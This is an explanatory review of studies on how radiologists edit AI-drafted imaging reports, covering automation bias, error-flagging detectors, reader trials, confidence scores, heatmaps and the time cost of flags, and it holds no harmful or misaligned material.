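Suppose a radiologist corrects 60% of the serious errors in AI drafts without flags. Suppose also that a detector flags 28% of these errors, which is RadFlag's overall recall for MedVersa, and that the radiologist corrects 90% of the flagged ones. If the radiologist still corrects 60% of the unflagged errors, the total rises to 68%. If the correction rate for unflagged errors falls below 48%, the radiologist corrects fewer errors with flags than without them.

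The 60% is only a guess, since human readers vary widely. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors. In another, twelve radiologists looked for omissions that could be inferred from the rest of the report. They caught between 42% and 92%, averaging 62%.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious the image looks. They also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

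| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong that often. But a lower error rate wouldn't necessarily make readers safer, because they have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. A draft report supplies the wording as well as the conclusion. According to the review, it is plausible but untested that fluent, assured language strengthens the bias.

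### Speed and accuracy with AI drafts

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with simulated drafts. A board-certified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CTs, starting from a normal template for some and from a draft for others. GPT-4 made the drafts by adding findings from the original reports to the template. It also introduced one to three errors, such as false or missing findings, into half of the drafts.

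The median time per report fell 24%, from 573 to 435 seconds. One reader's median fell from 678 to 356 seconds, while another's fell only from 904 to 879.

An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with the template, which works out to 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, drafts could have done anything from reducing errors by 70% to increasing them by 75%.

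About half of the 30 drafts contained a planted error. The readers presumably corrected some of these errors, but Acosta and colleagues don't report how many. Any remaining errors that seemed harmless would not have counted. Four of the seven authors work for a2z Radiology AI, a company in this field.

Newer studies also found that drafts save time. In a retrospective test with five radiologists and 758 chest X-rays, AI-written preliminary reports cut the average reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds (Diagnostic Imaging, *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*). Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *NV-Reason-CT* that radiologists' average time per CT fell by half in a preliminary study of their own model. Corbière and colleagues had found 0.38 unsupported or misstated findings per report in that model's chest CT drafts, so the faster reading is an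 improvement only if radiologists still catch these errors.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* is one of two prospective studies done in clinical practice. Two junior radiologists independently reported on each patient's X-ray, one by editing an AI draft and the other without a draft. The mean quality score was 4.36 for reports based on drafts and 4.12 for the others. A senior radiologist then revised the reports before the hospital issued them, so the scores don't show what happens when the person who edits the draft is also the last to read it.

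*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* found that drafts made documentation faster without reducing clinical quality. The study was not randomised and had no independent report on the same image to compare with each edited draft.

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the report format. Six residents and two medical students reported on the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times: in free text, on an empty form that listed the findings to grade, and on the form already filled in by an AI model. Six expert radiologists supplied the reference grades.

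| | Average time per X-ray | Agreement with the experts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 88 seconds | 0.58 |
| Empty form | 37 seconds | 0.60 |
| Form filled in by AI | 25 seconds | 0.71 |
| AI alone | – | 0.81 |

Most of the time saved came from the form rather than the AI. The readers did better with the AI's suggestions than without them, but worse than the AI alone, so they must have overruled it many times when it was right. Khoobi and colleagues had told them that the model was a work in progress and might make mistakes, and six of the eight reported low trust in it, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting*. Radiologists can therefore trust software too little as well as too much, and how a hospital introduces it may affect which happens. All the readers used the AI in their last session, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

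### The First Read evaluation

On November 30, 2026, Aidoc released an evaluation of its drafting product, First Read. The evaluation covered more than 20,000 CTs and chest X-rays that radiologists had read with or without the product, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialists rated the reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, in which radiologists grade how far they agree with a colleague's reading.

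| | With First Read | Without First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

That is about one fewer important discrepancy in every 50 CT reports and one fewer in every 67 X-ray reports. These results are more relevant than most because they concern the reports radiologists wrote with the draft available, not the draft itself.

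The percentages are also preliminary, and they come from the company that makes the product and presumably paid for the study. No paper on the study seems to have appeared. The percentages alone can't rule out that the cases read with First Read were easier, or that the radiologists who used it were better. They also can't isolate the effect of flags, if the drafts had any, because the study compared having the whole product with not having it.

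### Errors that the software doesn't mark

The clearest evidence on what happens when software misses something comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then interpreted the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions.

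The researchers chose many cases in which the AI was wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked a normal breast in another 14.

| Median result | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, where the AI had missed them | 71% | 39% |
| Normal cases cleared, where the AI had marked something | 21% | 39% |

When the AI missed the cancer, readers also paused on fewer points, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 unaided. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that readers searched less when the AI hadn't highlighted the right area. But this change seems too small to explain a drop of 32 percentage points. Readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

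Readers handled false alarms better with the AI than without it, possibly because each mark came with a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The software displayed every region that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with two marks at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it unaided, but only two did with the AI. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case they were following the AI here too and happened to benefit.

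The study is limited because every reader used the AI in the second round, few had much experience with such software, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, far more than is normal in a screening programme.

These results come from marks on images, so they don't transfer directly to sentences in a draft. The effect on unflagged sentences could be stronger, because an AI wrote the false statement and a detector then failed to flag it. It could also be weaker, because the radiologist has to read and sign the text.

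In the mammography study, correct detections fell by 45% in relative terms. If the correction rate for unflagged errors fell by the same proportion, the radiologist in the earlier example would correct 33% of them instead of 60%.

| Flag recall on serious errors | Total corrected if care doesn't change | Total corrected if care falls by 45% |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 60% | – |
| 28% | 68% | 49% |
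| 50% | 75% | 61% |
| 80% | 84% | 79% |

In the last column, a detector has to flag about 47% of serious errors to break even. Omissions make that harder because they always go unflagged.

Individual radiologists may respond differently to the same software. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without marks from detection software. On cases where the software had missed the finding, one radiologist's accuracy fell from 67% to 17% with the marks displayed. The other two improved, from 58% to 67% and from 42% to 58%. The published counts imply only 12 such cases, so these improvements amount to one case and two cases.

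In a 2025 study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI marked and less on the rest of the breast (AuntMinnie, *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*). They also detected cancer more accurately (RSNA, 2025). Directing attention isn't harmful in itself, but it is risky when the error is outside the marked area.

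Not all readers handle false alarms well. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of the brain's blood vessels. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both with and without the AI. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a study in which extra false positives made several pairings of radiologist and AI product less accurate on effusions and nodules, even though four of the five radiologists felt more confident.

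A false alarm on an image suggests an abnormality that isn't there, whereas a false alarm on a draft report suggests that a correct sentence is wrong. An inexperienced reader who sees a flag on "small pneumothorax" might therefore delete a true finding.

### Confidence and explanations

Showing radiologists the software's confidence or reasoning might help them decide when to trust it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an August 2026 study from Seoul in which ten readers diagnosed 100 past chest cases with suggestions from a language model. GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when working from radiologists' descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o, which received the actual images, was right in 27%.

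The readers were more likely to use the advice well when the model's confidence was high (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). The model may have been right more often when it was more confident, so the first result doesn't prove that displaying a confidence score helps.

Better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept its wrong ones (1.71). In one case, the model diagnosed the wrong kind of tumor but gave a persuasive account of the CT, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

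Visual explanations did better in a simulation by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice plus a heatmap, a colored overlay of the regions that influenced the model. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists saw half of the altered recommendations before making their own decision and the other half afterwards. The table shows how often they followed the altered advice.

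| | Advice shown first | Radiologist decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Advice with a heatmap | 17.8% | 17.2% |

The readers saw the heatmaps in the last phase and may have learned to be more careful by then. The result also may not apply to real errors. The researchers altered the recommendation, but the heatmap presumably still reflected the model's original calculation, so it could reveal the mismatch. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may support the mistake.

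More explanation also means more text to check. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists who received only a label, such as "pneumothorax", saved almost no time because they still had to find and describe the abnormality. They saved substantial time when the model supplied its full reasoning and a completed report, but this fuller output could also most easily mislead a reader.

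### Ways to show that a sentence is doubtful

A search found no reader study that randomly assigned flags to AI-drafted imaging reports. The closest evidence is the small test of CARE on medical summaries, in which clinicians seemed to ignore many of the omissions the software displayed. The arguments for each design below therefore rely on related studies and reasoning.

Highlighting a doubtful sentence is the simplest option. It keeps true findings in the draft and shows the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist may assume the unmarked text has passed a check. The software in Acosta and colleagues' pilot instead highlighted every abnormal finding, right or wrong. This needs no hallucination detector and doesn't imply that some abnormal findings are more reliable than others. However, it would leave a false "no pneumothorax" unmarked and might highlight half the report on a complicated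 CT.

A numeric score is more informative than a highlight, since a radiologist could treat a sentence with a 60% risk of error differently from one with a 15% risk. But the scores must be accurate, and about a third of the sentences with ConRad's maximum confidence lacked support. The mammography study also suggests that readers may treat a low suspicion score as a reason to move on. Until a hospital has calibrated the scores on its own cases, two or three broad levels would probably mislead radiologists less than exact percentages.

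The software could also hide the doubtful text so that it can't mislead the radiologist. But hiding a sentence creates an omission if the finding is real, and the mammography results show how easily readers overlook findings that the software hasn't marked. A better version might replace "small left pleural effusion" with a blank field for the pleura, which the radiologist has to fill in before signing. This would direct attention to the right part of the image without suggesting an answer, but it would take longer than confirming a correct sentence.

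Reading the image before seeing the draft should give radiologists an independent opinion to defend, but it doesn't prevent them from giving in to the software. Pesapane recommends an unaided first reading, with a written record of the reader's impression. In his own simulation, however, readers gave in at similar rates with a first reading (33.9%) and without one (36.1%). The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because the first counts correct decisions that readers changed for the worse, while the second probably includes some cases they would have got wrong anyway.

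A first reading also uses some of the time that drafts save, though a short form might make it quicker. Khoobi and colleagues' readers needed 37 seconds to complete the empty form, less than half the time they needed for free text. Software could then compare the completed form with the draft and flag only the disagreements. Those flags would be based on a human reading of the image, so they could reveal omissions as well as hallucinated findings.

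*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes labelling each piece of text with its origin, such as a measurement, an earlier report or an AI model. It also proposes drafting the impression only from findings that a radiologist has confirmed or that link to evidence. If confirmation were compulsory, a hallucinated effusion in the findings couldn't reach the impression until a radiologist had confirmed it. But radiologists may click to confirm findings without checking them carefully, and the proposal hasn't been tested in a reader study.

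### The cost of too many flags

Every flag takes time to check, including the false ones. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to sort true detections from false ones. In the mammography study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

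Checking even one flag per report can take up all the time that a draft saves on a chest X-ray. Preliminary reports saved about 14 seconds per X-ray in the five-radiologist study, so spending 15 seconds on a flag would cancel the gain. RadFlag produced about one flag per report on MedVersa's drafts at its looser setting. Chest CT leaves more time for checking flags, since drafts saved 138 seconds per report in Acosta and colleagues' pilot.

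When false alarms are frequent, radiologists can also learn to dismiss flags without checking them, especially if true flags are as rare as in the Dutch study, where about 150 flags led to one confirmed omission. The burden of flags may differ between radiologists. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, the share of reports the proofreading agent flagged ranged from 4.8% for one radiologist to 27.5% for another. Most flags concerned mismatches within or between the findings and the impression, so differences in writing style may explain part of the range.

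The mammography researchers want software that misses fewer cancers without displaying more marks, which changing the threshold can't achieve. A hospital with a fixed amount of time for checking could instead limit the number of flags per report and rank them by the harm each error would do, but it would need a detector that reliably ranks serious errors first.
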